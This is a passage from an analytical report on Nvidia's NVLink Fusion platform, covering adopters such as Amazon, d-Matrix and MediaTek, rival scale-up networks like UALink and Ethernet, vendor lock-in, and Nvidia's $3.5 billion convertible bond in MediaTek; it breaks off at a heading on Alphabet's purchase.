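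Amazon's experience suggests that a common rack is attractive even to a company that can build its own, and that such a company may keep developing its own network alongside NVLink. A smaller MediaTek customer would avoid more work than Amazon does, but it would have fewer alternatives if Nvidia's parts were late.

### d-Matrix's Raptor

The startup d-Matrix makes chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. In September 2026 it said it would connect its next XPU, Raptor, through NVLink Fusion. It is taking much more of the platform than Amazon is. According to StorageReview, the design includes Nvidia's Vera CPUs, NVLink switches, network cards, storage and security processors, and Ethernet equipment, all in an MGX rack. Nvidia says d-Matrix plans to join its XPUs in one scale-up network, and that its racks can work alongside racks of Nvidia GPUs.

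Raptor stacks a DRAM chip and a compute chip in one package. StorageNewsletter reports that d-Matrix has successfully tested this memory design on an earlier chip called Pavehawk. That makes Raptor's memory less risky, but d-Matrix has not said that Pavehawk connected to NVLink. NVLink Fusion also appears not to require adopters to use NVHBM, since d-Matrix uses its own memory in Raptor.

In its announcement, d-Matrix said it expected Raptor to reach tape-out before the end of 2026 and the first MGX racks with Raptor to be available in the fourth quarter of 2027. That leaves about a year to make the chips, package them, get them working and test them in racks. Manufacturing alone takes several months on an advanced process, so a fault that required a new version of the chip would probably push the racks into 2028.

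A ready-made rack should help most in that final year. Engineers can put the first working packages into a standard tray and look for faults in their own chip, while the rack's builders already know the switches, cables and cooling. d-Matrix says this route is faster and less risky, but it has not published the schedule it would have followed with its own rack.

### Marvell, Fujitsu, Qualcomm and SiFive

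Four other companies often appear in accounts of NVLink Fusion, but they have committed to different things, and most of their plans would not test the chiplet.

Marvell is the most similar to MediaTek because it also designs custom chips for other companies. It has committed to offering NVLink Fusion to customers, so any resulting XPU would be a customer's product, and the customer would normally decide when to announce it.

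Fujitsu and Qualcomm joined at launch to connect their own CPUs to Nvidia's GPUs. Fujitsu's candidate is MONAKA, an Arm-based server processor. A working CPU from either company would be evidence about NVLink-C2C and Nvidia's willingness to support other companies' processors, but not about how an XPU performs when connected through the chiplet.

SiFive licenses processor designs based on RISC-V, an open alternative to Arm's architecture. It has adopted NVLink Fusion for its data-center designs, but its licensees would have to build the chips.

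In September 2026, Nvidia listed Marvell, Fujitsu and SiFive among its partners but gave no chip or date for any of them. Qualcomm was not on the list, and Nvidia gave no reason. Because the list was short and appeared in an announcement about another company, Qualcomm's absence is weak evidence that it has left. Being listed is equally weak evidence that a company has working silicon.

### Results from real systems

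Amazon and d-Matrix expect their first racks in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, so neither has a finished system to measure. Nvidia's announcements about these two companies and MediaTek include no test results for another company's XPUs in an NVLink rack.

The performance figure that NVIDIA published with the Trainium4 news comes from its own GPUs. NVIDIA says that connecting 72 accelerators can triple inference performance and revenue, based on a comparison of a GB200 NVL72 with B200 GPUs in groups of eight. Because both systems use NVLink switches, the comparison supports the case for a larger scale-up network but does not isolate the effect of NVLink. Amazon's 144-chip Trainium3 systems have a larger network without NVLink.

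In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report that Amazon's Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, an independent inference benchmark run by their firm, SemiAnalysis. This result indicates that a custom accelerator can compete on cost without NVLink, at least when its owner has spent several generations developing the chip, network and software together. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027.

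Amazon has also become faster at installing its own systems. According to 智东西, AWS ramped up deployment of Trainium3 30% faster than Trainium2. For an experienced company, the fair comparison for NVLink Fusion is therefore an in-house process that is also improving. A company designing its first XPU has no such process, so d-Matrix's progress from tape-out to working racks should be a better guide to what it can expect.

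## MediaTek's custom-chip customers and when they could use NVLink Fusion

MediaTek shipped its first AI accelerator in September 2026 and expects it to bring in $2.5 billion in the last quarter of the year. All of that revenue comes from one customer, which analysts identify as Google. Google's accelerators do not use NVLink, so MediaTek's custom-chip business is growing quickly without NVLink Fusion, and any accelerator that uses the platform will come later.

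### How MediaTek's forecasts rose

In October 2025, chief executive Rick Tsai said MediaTek was on track to earn $1 billion from cloud AI chips in 2026 and several billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). MediaTek (2026) doubled the 2026 figure on its April 30 earnings call and also raised its market share target in July. EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026) summarizes the latest figures, from the October 30 call.

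| Date of call | Accelerator revenue in 2026 | Size of the custom accelerator market | MediaTek's target share | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | $1 billion | $50 billion | At least 10–15% | $5–7.5 billion |
| April 30, 2026 | About $2 billion, in the fourth quarter | $70–80 billion in 2027 | 10–15% | $7–12 billion |
| July 31, 2026 | More than $2 billion | $80 billion in 2027 | 15–20% | $12–16 billion |
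| October 30, 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $80 billion in 2027 | About 20% | About $16 billion |

The last column multiplies the market by the share, except in the bottom row, where $16 billion is MediaTek's forecast for 2027. The market sizes are also MediaTek's estimates. Tsai described the April estimate, which was for 2027, as "first order in nature". It replaced the previous call's estimate of $70 billion for 2028.

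The fourth-quarter forecast looks fairly safe because many of the chips already existed when MediaTek made it. *Shipped Chips* (Sean, 2026) reports that most of the first accelerators were still in stock at the end of September. MediaTek's inventory across all products had risen to 127 days, from 68 a year earlier.

The 2027 forecast of $16 billion is more ambitious, requiring an average of $4 billion per quarter, 60% more than MediaTek expects for the fourth quarter of 2026. Tsai expects the whole company to bring in just over $21 billion in 2026, according to SETN's *輝達都說讚！聯發科25連翻33倍 蔡力行：快來買我們家股票*, so one accelerator program would bring in about three-quarters as much in 2027 as all of MediaTek's products in 2026. Supply may be a bigger limit than demand, since MediaTek said on the October call that it was still working with suppliers to secure more capacity.

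### The first project: Google's TPU

MediaTek refers to its first accelerator customer only as a large US cloud company. TrendForce links the project to Google's TPU v8t. On the April call, a UBS analyst said that the customer had presented its new products a week earlier and that MediaTek's chip seemed to be the one for training. Without naming the customer, Tsai replied that there were two chips and that both could do the job. Google had just introduced separate TPUs for training and inference. Its parent, Alphabet, has also bought MediaTek bonds.

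MediaTek probably designed only part of the chip. In April, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether MediaTek's next project could include more than the I/O die, which handles a package's outside connections. Tsai would not discuss the customer's architecture, but said MediaTek was adding more value in silicon and packaging. If MediaTek designed only the I/O die for the first chip, as the analyst's question implied, its main contribution was the SerDes and the circuits around them. In an XPU with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's chiplet would handle much of that work.

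Google connects TPUs with its own network, the Inter-Chip Interconnect. In its large training systems, the network is a three-dimensional grid with opposite faces joined, so each TPU links directly to six neighbors. Messages to more distant TPUs pass through other TPUs. In a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, the size of Google's TPU v4 system, the farthest pair is 24 links apart, while a message in an NVL72 rack crosses a single switch. But this design lets Google connect far more chips. Its Ironwood TPU, from 2025, works in groups of up to 9,216, which is 128 times as many accelerators as an NVL72 connects.

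An NVLink Fusion chiplet would have no purpose in such a system unless Google gave up this network and rewrote the software that plans traffic across it. MediaTek could therefore earn its $16 billion in 2027 without selling any XPUs with NVLink. The TPU project does give other customers evidence that MediaTek can bring a large accelerator into volume production, which it had not done before.

### The second-generation chip

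MediaTek is also working on the same customer's next accelerator. Tsai said in April that it would be bigger, much more powerful and more expensive than the first. Analysts and the trade press call it TPU v9.

MediaTek has slightly changed its dates for this chip, or at least how it describes them. In October 2025, Tsai expected revenue from "another project", probably this one, to start in 2028. In April 2026, MediaTek aimed to start mass production by the end of 2027. In July it said high-volume production would come in 2028, and in October it specified the first quarter. Production usually increases gradually, so a start in December 2027 and high volume in March 2028 could be the same plan. At most, the statements suggest a delay of about one quarter.

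*MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (Liu, 2026) described market reports on October 20 that Google was revising the design, which could delay volume production. The headline also attributed the potential delay to the yield (the share of finished parts that work) of the glass substrate, the base that connects the dies to the circuit board.

#### Why packaging yield matters

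The accelerator uses EMIB, an Intel packaging technology, according to *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026). In TSMC's competing technology, CoWoS, dies sit on a large layer called an interposer, which carries the fine wiring between them. EMIB instead embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies meet. This avoids the large interposer and suits very big packages, but it makes the substrate harder to manufacture.

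Intel also offers a way around a shortage of packaging capacity. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that he welcomed other companies' packaging if it met customers' needs. *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases* (Liu, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the shortage had already held back some customers' growth.

Small differences in how reliably parts are attached have a large effect on yield. If a package contains twelve dies and memory stacks, and each has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, about 89% of packages will work. If that chance falls to 97%, only about 69% will.

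MediaTek has consistently denied that packaging is a problem. In April, Tsai said that execution on the newer of its two packaging technologies was "getting quite good". Liu reports that by the July call, MediaTek considered EMIB yield very good. In its prepared remarks that day, MediaTek said the chip's yield and reliability were "on track" for 2028. This is a weaker claim, since yield can be on track without yet being high enough for mass production. According to Liu, Tsai and chief financial officer David Ku responded to the rumors about delays and yield on October 30 and kept the date in the first quarter of 2028.

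The yields MediaTek discussed in July may come from test packages. EconoTimes, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that the chip will first tape out in January 2027. If so, the final dies did not exist in July. Test packages can show that the bridges and substrate work at the planned size, but the real dies will produce heat in different places and may warp the package differently.

MediaTek's date is better evidence than the rumors because it comes from the company doing the work, and MediaTek repeated it after the rumors appeared. But high-volume production is more than a year away, which leaves time for problems. SETN's *聯發科強攻AI先進封裝！重金挖角英特爾退休老將 出任資深副總* reports that in November MediaTek hired Navid Shahriari, a former Intel executive vice president with 37 years of experience in chips and packaging.

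A MediaTek customer that wants NVLink would face some of the same risks. Either CoWoS or EMIB can provide the fine wiring that Nvidia's chiplet needs, but Nvidia and MediaTek have not said which one they tested it with. Results from one may not apply to the other.

### The second customer

MediaTek has also won a second customer for custom accelerators and expects the first revenue from that customer in 2028. It has not disclosed the customer's name, the contract's value or the number of chips, according to TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026).

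The second customer could be the first to use NVLink Fusion through MediaTek, but there is little evidence for this. MediaTek confirmed the customer two months after the Nvidia announcement, so the timing is possible. However, MediaTek said in April that talks on some new ASIC projects were in their final stages. If the second customer was part of those talks, it may have chosen its network before MediaTek and Nvidia announced the fuller platform. It could still have chosen NVLink under the 2025 program. MediaTek also supports UALink, and TelecomLead's account of the October call does not connect NVLink Fusion to any particular project.

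### The earliest date for a MediaTek XPU with NVLink

The second-generation TPU gives a rough idea of how long a new project takes. If it is the project Tsai mentioned on October 31, 2025, high-volume production will begin 26 to 29 months after that date, and the whole project will take longer because work had already begun. A newcomer would probably need more time still, since this is a follow-on chip for a customer that has designed accelerators for a decade.

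The last stage, which starts at tape-out, takes about a year. For the TPU, it will take 12 to 14 months if the chip tapes out in January 2027 and reaches high-volume production in the first quarter of 2028. The startup d-Matrix has allowed about the same time between tape-out and its first NVLink racks.

The table applies these intervals to three possible projects. The last row uses ServeTheHome's estimate that a chip usually takes three to four years to design.

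| Project | Time needed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Already under way, with tape-out in mid-2027 | 12–14 months from tape-out | Summer 2028 |
| Started in September 2026, at the pace of the second-generation TPU | At least 26–29 months | November 2028 to early 2029 |
| Started in September 2026, at a more usual pace | 36–48 months | September 2029 to September 2030 |

A MediaTek XPU with NVLink could appear in 2028, but probably only if its design began before the August 2026 announcement. For a customer that started afterward, 2029 is more realistic. Once the chip is available, the operator still needs time to install and test racks.

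AI could shorten the design stage, as it did for part of Amazon's Trainium4, but faster design does little to speed up manufacturing or package testing. If AI cut the entire design stage to six months, a project started in September 2026 would reach tape-out in March 2027 and volume production in about March 2028. Volume production before 2028 would require a project already close to tape-out in late 2026, and neither company has announced one.

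MediaTek is making progress on some of the necessary parts. In April, it told investors that it was developing a die-to-die link that runs at 64 gigabits per second, the top speed in UCIe 3.0, and that it had built successful test chips for its next-generation data-center technologies. If the link follows the UCIe standard, MediaTek could use it on the XPU's side of the connection to the chiplet. Optics should not delay the first products, since Ku said that none of the projects MediaTek was working on or bidding for through 2028 and 2029 strictly required co-packaged optics.

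Limited manufacturing capacity could delay an XPU with NVLink even if its design is ready. The chip would need advanced wafers, packaging and memory while MediaTek is trying to get more of them for the TPU. On the April call, an analyst asked how MediaTek would divide its wafers between ASIC projects and its own chips if it received only 80% of what it wanted, but Ku would not discuss the company's policy. A small new customer has reason to ask for guaranteed capacity in its contract, because it would otherwise compete for supply with a project worth $16 billion a year.

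In September 2026, the chief executives of Nvidia and MediaTek, Jensen Huang and Tsai, described a ten-year partnership plan that includes connecting MediaTek's XPUs to NVLink Fusion, according to SETN's *黃仁勳、蔡力行同台受訪秀兄弟情！相識25年 砸1107億合作「十年藍圖」*. For a ten-year plan, a first chip in 2029 would not be late.

### Which customers would want one

The most likely customer is a cloud company that already runs many racks of Nvidia GPUs and wants its own accelerator for a large, steady workload. It has the buildings, cooling and trained staff for MGX racks. An XPU would suit many smaller cloud companies less well, because they rent accelerators to customers who expect to run CUDA software.

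A developer of frontier AI models might want the platform even more. It knows its models well enough to specify a chip for them, but it may never have built a rack or a scale-up network. On MediaTek's April call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said that some buyers, including Anthropic, required support for full racks and might not buy from a company that supplied only chips. Ku replied that racks were part of MediaTek's business and that it was discussing them with customers, although its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 included no revenue from them. With NVLink Fusion, MediaTek could offer these buyers a rack without developing one itself.

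Companies with their own networks have much less reason to use NVLink Fusion. Google, MediaTek's largest customer, is the clearest example. Companies with strong chip teams may not need MediaTek to get NVLink Fusion. Amazon works with Nvidia directly, and a Citi analyst told MediaTek in April that more cloud companies were taking over design work they used to leave to partners.

Customers that mainly want to finish a chip sooner and don't need Nvidia's rack also have less reason to choose NVLink Fusion. MediaTek promises that its own circuit blocks will shorten time to market too, and it is developing custom HBM.

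MediaTek had not publicly connected any customer to NVLink Fusion when it reported its results on October 30. It has not named Google on its earnings calls, even while shipping Google's TPU, so it could have an NVLink customer long before the public learns of it. The customer or Nvidia may announce the project first, as happened with Amazon and d-Matrix.

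## Other ways to connect custom accelerators, and the cost of depending on Nvidia

A custom XPU can join a fast scale-up network without NVLink. Dave Lazovsky, who runs Marvell's data-center networking business, described three routes that large companies were taking in 2026. Some use Ethernet, some use an open standard called UALink, and one is building its own network, according to the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻's *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！* (2026). All three avoid Nvidia's switches but leave more of the work to the customer. UALink also lost a major supplier in December 2026.

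### UALink

Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is a standard for a scale-up network whose parts can come from any maker. A consortium with more than 100 members published version 1.0 in April 2025. APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025) describes UALink as memory-semantic. This means an XPU reads and writes another XPU's memory directly, as it can over NVLink, instead of sending a message for software at the other end to handle.

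Each UALink lane carries 200 gigabits per second, and a network can have up to 1,024 accelerators, according to insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025). A four-lane port carries a maximum of 800 gigabits per second, and the designer chooses the number of ports (UALink Consortium, 2025). An XPU would need 18 of these ports, or 72 lanes, to match NVLink 6's 1.8 TB/s in each direction.

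A single layer of switches is unlikely to reach the limit of 1,024 accelerators soon. In Converge Digest's *Kurtis Bowman, Chairman, UALink Consortium*, Bowman describes switch designs with 256 to 512 lanes. Each accelerator typically has two lanes to a switch, in case one fails, so a switch can serve 128 to 256 accelerators. An accelerator with 72 lanes would connect to 36 of these switches in parallel. This layer of switches would still join up to 256 accelerators, more than three times as many as an NVL72.

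Bowman also says that Ethernet needs three to four times as much silicon as UALink, and therefore more power. He has an interest in promoting UALink, but Lazovsky, whose company was developing both kinds of switch, also considered it inherently more efficient.

Marvell has nevertheless given up on native UALink switches, which are built specifically for the standard. In 2025 it offered customers both UALink controllers for their accelerators and custom switches to connect them. Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, reports that Marvell will now concentrate on Ethernet. Marvell's chief executive told investors that "Ethernet always wins".

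UALink hardware was already behind NVLink before Marvell's decision. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* had forecast chips in meaningful volume no earlier than late 2026 and commercial products in 2027. Other companies can still build native UALink switches because the specification is open, but a customer that designs native UALink ports into an XPU now has to find a supplier for the switches.

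UALink may survive mainly as a set of messages that travel through Ethernet switches, an approach called UALink over Ethernet. AMD uses it in its 72-GPU Helios racks, according to SemiAnalysis' *UALink*. Marvell also plans to support it.

### Ethernet for scale-up networks

Ordinary Ethernet suits the scale-out network, where messages are large and may cross several switches. A scale-up network carries many small messages that must each arrive quickly over one switch. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* describes standard Ethernet as far behind in performance unless a company puts significant effort into its own version.

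Two overlapping projects aim to make that effort unnecessary. Broadcom published a specification called Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE) in 2025 and wanted the Open Compute Project (OCP) to standardize it. That October, OCP launched Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). Arista's *The Sun Rises on Scale-Up Ethernet* lists its founders as including Broadcom, Marvell, AMD, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, which sells Ethernet switches as well as NVLink. Participation grew from 12 companies to more than 175 in four months, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics*.

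The main change in version 1.0 of ESUN, released in February 2026, is that it drops the IP header (Keysight, *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header*, 2026). The header contains the addresses that routers use to send a packet from one network to another. Packets in a scale-up network don't need it because they never leave that network.

The saving matters for small messages. An IP header takes at least 20 bytes, and Ethernet's own framing, including the gap between packets, takes another 38. If a packet carries 64 bytes of data, the data make up 52% of the total with an IP header and 63% without one, before counting any other headers. With 4,096 bytes of data, the share is about 99% either way.

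ESUN does not specify a transport, the rules accelerators use to confirm that data have arrived and to resend any that have not. An XPU's designers have to choose one and build it into the chip. Broadcom (2026) lists several that can run over scale-up Ethernet, including its own SUE-T, UALink over Ethernet and a version from Meta. How directly one XPU can reach another's memory depends on the transport chosen, although Arista describes low-overhead memory access as a goal of the whole effort.

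Broadcom envisions scale-up networks of fewer than 2,000 accelerators, with a round-trip time of less than 5 microseconds. *Ethernet Standards for Scale-Up AI* (Ames, 2026) sets a stricter target of less than 1 microsecond inside a rack. Nvidia's published latency comparison does not cover equipment built to meet these targets.

Switch chips that are fast enough already exist. Broadcom announced in July 2025 that it was shipping Tomahawk Ultra, a 51.2-terabit-per-second Ethernet switch chip for scale-up networks. Matching NVLink 6's speed of 14.4 terabits per second for each of 72 XPUs would take about 1,037 terabits per second of switch capacity, or at least 21 of these chips. The customer would still need the transport on its XPU, communication software, and a rack to hold everything.

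More suppliers are entering the market. Astera Labs, an NVLink Fusion partner, expects its own Scorpio switches to be its largest source of revenue by the end of 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver*). Cornelis Networks, an Intel spin-off, announced in September that it would develop an open alternative to NVLink, with possible backing from Qualcomm (Martin, 2026, *Cornelis Mounts Scale-Up Challenge To Nvidia, Teases Potential Qualcomm Tie-Up*). Qualcomm joined NVLink Fusion for its CPUs, so it may want a different network for its accelerators.

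### A network of one's own

Google built its own scale-up network for its Ironwood TPUs, and Amazon built one for Trainium3. Both use them in very large systems. Owning the network lets a company tailor it to its models and decide when to replace it.

Few companies can afford this. Lazovsky estimates that about four companies make up more than 75% of the market for data-center infrastructure. Even they rely on suppliers for parts of the work. Marvell, for example, puts its engineers in these customers' development teams and starts planning switches with them years in advance.

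The table compares the options as of December 2026, with both directions of traffic added together.

| | NVLink 6 | Native UALink | Scale-up Ethernet | Own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per accelerator | 3.6 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s per port; 18 ports would match NVLink 6 | 0.2 TB/s per 800-gigabit port | Owner's choice; 1.2 TB/s for Ironwood |
| Accelerators joined | 72 | Up to 1,024 in the standard; 128–256 with typical wiring | Fewer than 2,000, as a target | 144 for Trainium3; 9,216 for Ironwood |
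| Access to other accelerators' memory | Direct | Direct | Depends on the transport | Owner's choice |
| Switch suppliers | Nvidia | Open to any maker; Marvell has withdrawn | Broadcom, Marvell and others | Owner and its design partners |
| Hardware | In use with GPUs; first XPU racks due in late 2027 | Products were expected in 2027 | Switch chips on sale | In use at Google and Amazon |

IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* describes a larger technical gap than the table suggests, arguing that UALink and SUE lack NVLink's memory coherence and its direct connections between accelerators. But accelerators in an NVL72 also communicate through switches, and Nvidia has not promised coherence for XPUs across the rack. On the published evidence, NVLink's clearest advantage over UALink is that operators already run it in large numbers of racks.

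### When a MediaTek customer has to choose

MediaTek develops technology for NVLink, UALink and Ultra Ethernet, according to ABI Research's *MediaTek Analyst Day 2026* (2026). Ultra Ethernet is mainly for the scale-out network, so a customer could use it with either NVLink or UALink. MediaTek's work on Google's TPU shows that it can also design for a customer's own network.

ABI Research advised MediaTek in April to promote itself as a counterweight to vendor lock-in. After the August announcement, IEEE ComSoc argued that the Nvidia deal effectively binds MediaTek to Nvidia's ecosystem. Marvell's experience suggests otherwise, since it kept developing rival networks after accepting Nvidia's investment. When Marvell dropped native UALink switches, it chose Ethernet instead of relying on NVLink alone. MediaTek has not announced any change to its UALink plans.

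Changing networks becomes expensive well before the chip exists. While architects are still comparing options, a change takes little more than their time. Once engineers have laid out the edges of the compute die, a change affects the ports, the on-chip network behind them and the arrangement of dies in the package. After tape-out, the customer would probably need a new compute die and then another year or so to reach volume production. It would also have to replace the switches, redesign the trays and adapt its communication software.

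A separate network die can reduce this cost. UALink 2.0 came with a standard for using UALink in chips made from several dies, which might lead to an alternative to Nvidia's chiplet. That alternative is only worth planning for if someone sells the chiplet and compatible switches.

A customer could also build two complete sets of ports into every XPU, but the second set would take up die area and testing time even if the customer never used it.

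### What a customer still has to buy from Nvidia

At the 2025 launch, a system could have a custom CPU or a custom accelerator, but not both. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* concluded that this was a licensing rule rather than a technical limit, because the CPU does not use the NVLink network. The rule was probably meant to ensure that each system contained a major Nvidia processor.

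Nvidia has since dropped the rule, so a customer can now build an NVLink rack with no Nvidia CPU or GPU. An August 2025 rack diagram in slides by NVIDIA (2025) labels the CPU position "Vera/Custom" and the accelerator position "Rubin/XPU" in the same tray. In a technical post updated in December 2025, Nvidia explicitly offers "combined custom CPU and custom XPU configurations". Amazon plans to use such a configuration, pairing Trainium4 with its own Graviton CPUs.

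Nvidia has not published a license agreement or a list of mandatory parts, so the next table is inferred from its technical descriptions and from what Amazon and d-Matrix plan to use.

| Part | Must it come from Nvidia? |
|---|---|
| NVLink Fusion chiplet and its firmware | Yes |
| NVLink switches and the software that runs them | Yes, as far as Nvidia has disclosed |
| CPU | No; Arm, x86 and RISC-V designs are eligible |
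| NVLink-C2C | No; PCIe can connect the XPU to the CPU |
| Memory | Apparently not; d-Matrix uses its own |
| Network cards, storage and security processors | No |
| Scale-out switches | No |
| Rack, power and cooling | No; many companies make parts to the MGX design |

Customers may eventually have a second source of switches besides Nvidia. IEEE ComSoc reports that Marvell's partnership with Nvidia includes "NVLink Fusion-compatible scale-up networking". That could mean Marvell will supply switches, or only cables, optics and other parts that work with Nvidia's switches. Until one of the companies explains which, it is safer for a customer to assume that all its switches will come from Nvidia.

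Customers may take far more than the minimum, as d-Matrix plans to do. Nvidia doesn't require this in its public descriptions, but it also doesn't rule out better prices or earlier delivery for customers that buy more. The Next Platform describes licensing in general as haggling over price, which would favor a hyperscaler over a startup.

### The argument over independence

Companies order custom chips partly to escape Nvidia's prices, but NVLink Fusion makes Nvidia a supplier of parts those chips cannot work without. Counterpoint Research points out that Nvidia can now sell the network, rack, software and memory for an accelerator it did not build. IEEE ComSoc argues that Nvidia's partners give up architectural independence in return for access to NVLink Fusion.

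#### Price

A customer has the most bargaining power before it designs the chip. Suppose a company plans to install 100,000 XPUs, each of which will save it $10,000 a year compared with renting GPUs. After tape-out, moving to another network would cost $200 million in redesign and delay every XPU by a year, losing another $1 billion in savings. That comes to $12,000 per XPU, and Nvidia could in principle raise its prices by nearly that much before leaving became cheaper.

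A contract that fixes prices before the design begins would prevent this for one generation. Nvidia also has reasons not to overcharge a customer. Doing so would discourage others from joining, and some of the companies concerned are among the largest buyers of its GPUs. But these reasons protect customers less than a second supplier of the same part would.

#### Roadmap and supply

Nvidia also decides how quickly NVLink networks can grow. Lazovsky expects scale-up networks to expand from 144 XPUs to about 576 in the next wave. NVLink Fusion customers can currently connect 72, and if Nvidia's Kyber rack is late, their larger systems will be late too. A company that uses Ethernet can look for another switch maker, if that maker's switches support the transport on its XPU.

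If switches and cable spines ran short, XPU customers would compete for them with Nvidia's own racks. Nvidia would probably earn more from a rack that also contained 72 of its GPUs, so it would have a reason to fill orders for those racks first. It has not publicly promised XPU customers a share of supply.

#### What Nvidia would learn

To support an XPU, Nvidia's engineers would need to know its bandwidth, power, package layout and schedule. Nvidia would also learn from chiplet orders how many XPUs the customer planned to build, perhaps a year before the chips appeared. That information would help Nvidia price the GPUs it hopes to sell to the same company. Nvidia does not need to see the circuits inside the compute die, and a contract could restrict who reads the other information.

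Other suppliers learn similar confidential information about their customers. Marvell, for example, helps several large companies plan their future networks. But Nvidia, unlike Marvell, sells general-purpose GPUs that compete with its customers' custom accelerators, so those customers have more reason to ask for a strict separation between the engineers who support their chips and the teams that plan and sell GPUs.

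#### The reply

Nvidia responds that customers keep the part that makes their chip different. They still design the compute die, which Counterpoint Research calls the one piece that hyperscalers insist on owning, and they can get it into a working rack sooner. The GPUs are also the most expensive part of an Nvidia rack, so a company that replaces them with its own XPUs could spend much less on Nvidia even if it still paid for chiplets and switches.

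Open standards do not remove dependence on suppliers either. Marvell's withdrawal could leave a customer with UALink ports and no switch for them. An Ethernet customer has more suppliers to choose from, but may have to write software that Nvidia would have provided. A late network delays the XPU regardless of who makes the network.

### A company with a network team and one without

Meta is a good test of the argument because it already has many of the skills that NVLink Fusion would save a company from acquiring. It designs its own accelerators and networks. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes two of its network designs for large AI clusters, one of which can span entire data-center buildings. Meta also runs its own software on its switches and helped to launch ESUN.

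Meta also buys from Nvidia without depending on it in the same way. Its Minipack3N switch contains an Nvidia Ethernet chip. Meta controls that chip through SAI, a standard interface that also works with other makers' chips, so it can change suppliers without rewriting all its software. The NVLink switch has no such substitute. For Meta, the loss of independence would probably outweigh the help with the network.

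NVLink Fusion is much less risky for Amazon, which has its own network, NeuronLink, than for a company with no alternative. Amazon mainly wants the common rack and will probably keep NeuronLink, so it could use more of its own systems if Nvidia raised prices or delivered late.

By contrast, a developer of AI models that has never built a rack would depend on outside suppliers with any network, and with Ethernet it would have to coordinate several of them. If NVLink Fusion gets the imaginary company's 100,000 XPUs running six months sooner, the company gains $500 million, or $5,000 per XPU. Nvidia's parts could cost up to that much more per XPU than the alternative and still be worth buying. If the same company had a network team whose rack would be ready on time, NVLink Fusion would save it no time, and only savings elsewhere could justify a higher price.

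The reply is therefore convincing for the first chip of a company without a network team. But if the company never hires network engineers, it will have no credible alternative when it negotiates for its second and third chips, and Nvidia will know this. The company can protect itself by agreeing on prices, supply and years of support before the first design begins, and by using some of the time it saves to test its software on Ethernet.

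An XPU that uses NVHBM would also need a new memory interface if it switched to another network. If Nvidia allows ordinary HBM, a first-time customer could accept somewhat lower performance to make a later switch easier.

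## The $3.5 billion bond and what each company gains

On the day MediaTek announced its expanded NVLink Fusion offer, Nvidia agreed to lend the company $3.5 billion through a bond that can be converted into shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, bought part of the same issue. Alphabet is MediaTek's largest custom-chip customer and does not use NVLink.

### How the bond works

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for the borrower's shares at a price fixed in advance. If the shares rise above that price, the lender can convert and receive shares worth more than the loan. Otherwise, the lender can wait for repayment, and loses money only if the borrower cannot pay. The lender accepts a lower interest rate in return for this choice.

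MediaTek set the bond terms on August 31, 2026. It issued $3.9 billion of bonds, and Nvidia took 17,500 units worth $3.5 billion, or about 90%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026). The bonds pay no interest and convert at NT$4,513.75 per share, 15% above the August 31 closing price of NT$3,925. *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고* (황, 2026) gives September 8, 2026 as the issue date and September 8, 2031 as the repayment date. Holders can convert from three months after issue, so Nvidia can first convert around December 8, 2026.

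Chang and Kao (2026) report in *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering* that MediaTek called the offering the largest of its kind ever by a Taiwanese company. For comparison, Taiwanese companies together sold $4.4 billion of convertible bonds in the first three months of 2026, which the Taipei Times described as a record start to a year.

#### The share of MediaTek that Nvidia could own

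The share follows from the conversion price, the exchange rate and the number of MediaTek shares:

1. Nvidia's $3.5 billion was worth about NT$110.6 billion, by the conversion in 黃 (2026), *輝達豪撒千億力挺、聯發科開盤即漲停鎖死！ 黃仁勳這次看上什麼？*.
2. Dividing by NT$4,513.75 gives 24.5 million shares.
3. MediaTek has 1,605 million shares, according to the Taiwanese broker KGI in KGI's *雙贏合作* (2026). Converting the whole $3.9 billion issue would add 27.3 million, for a total of about 1,632 million.
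4. Nvidia's 24.5 million shares would be 1.5% of that total.

The same method gives 1.67% for all the bonds, which matches the maximum dilution that TrendForce reports. A 1.5% holding would not give Nvidia control of MediaTek, and bondholders have no votes until they convert. The companies did not announce a board seat for Nvidia.

The table shows what the bond could be worth to Nvidia, assuming the exchange rate stays the same and MediaTek repays the face value. The highest share price in the table is KGI's 12-month target.

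| MediaTek share price | Value of 24.5 million shares | Nvidia's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| NT$3,000 | $2.3 billion | Take repayment of $3.5 billion |
| NT$4,514 | $3.5 billion | Either |
| NT$6,600 | $5.1 billion | Convert, for a gain of $1.6 billion |

Nvidia pays for this protection by giving up interest. If it could earn 4% a year on a similar loan, it would forgo $140 million a year, or $700 million over five years. For conversion to make up for the lost interest, MediaTek's shares would have to reach about NT$5,420, 38% above their August 31 price.

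### Alphabet's purchase

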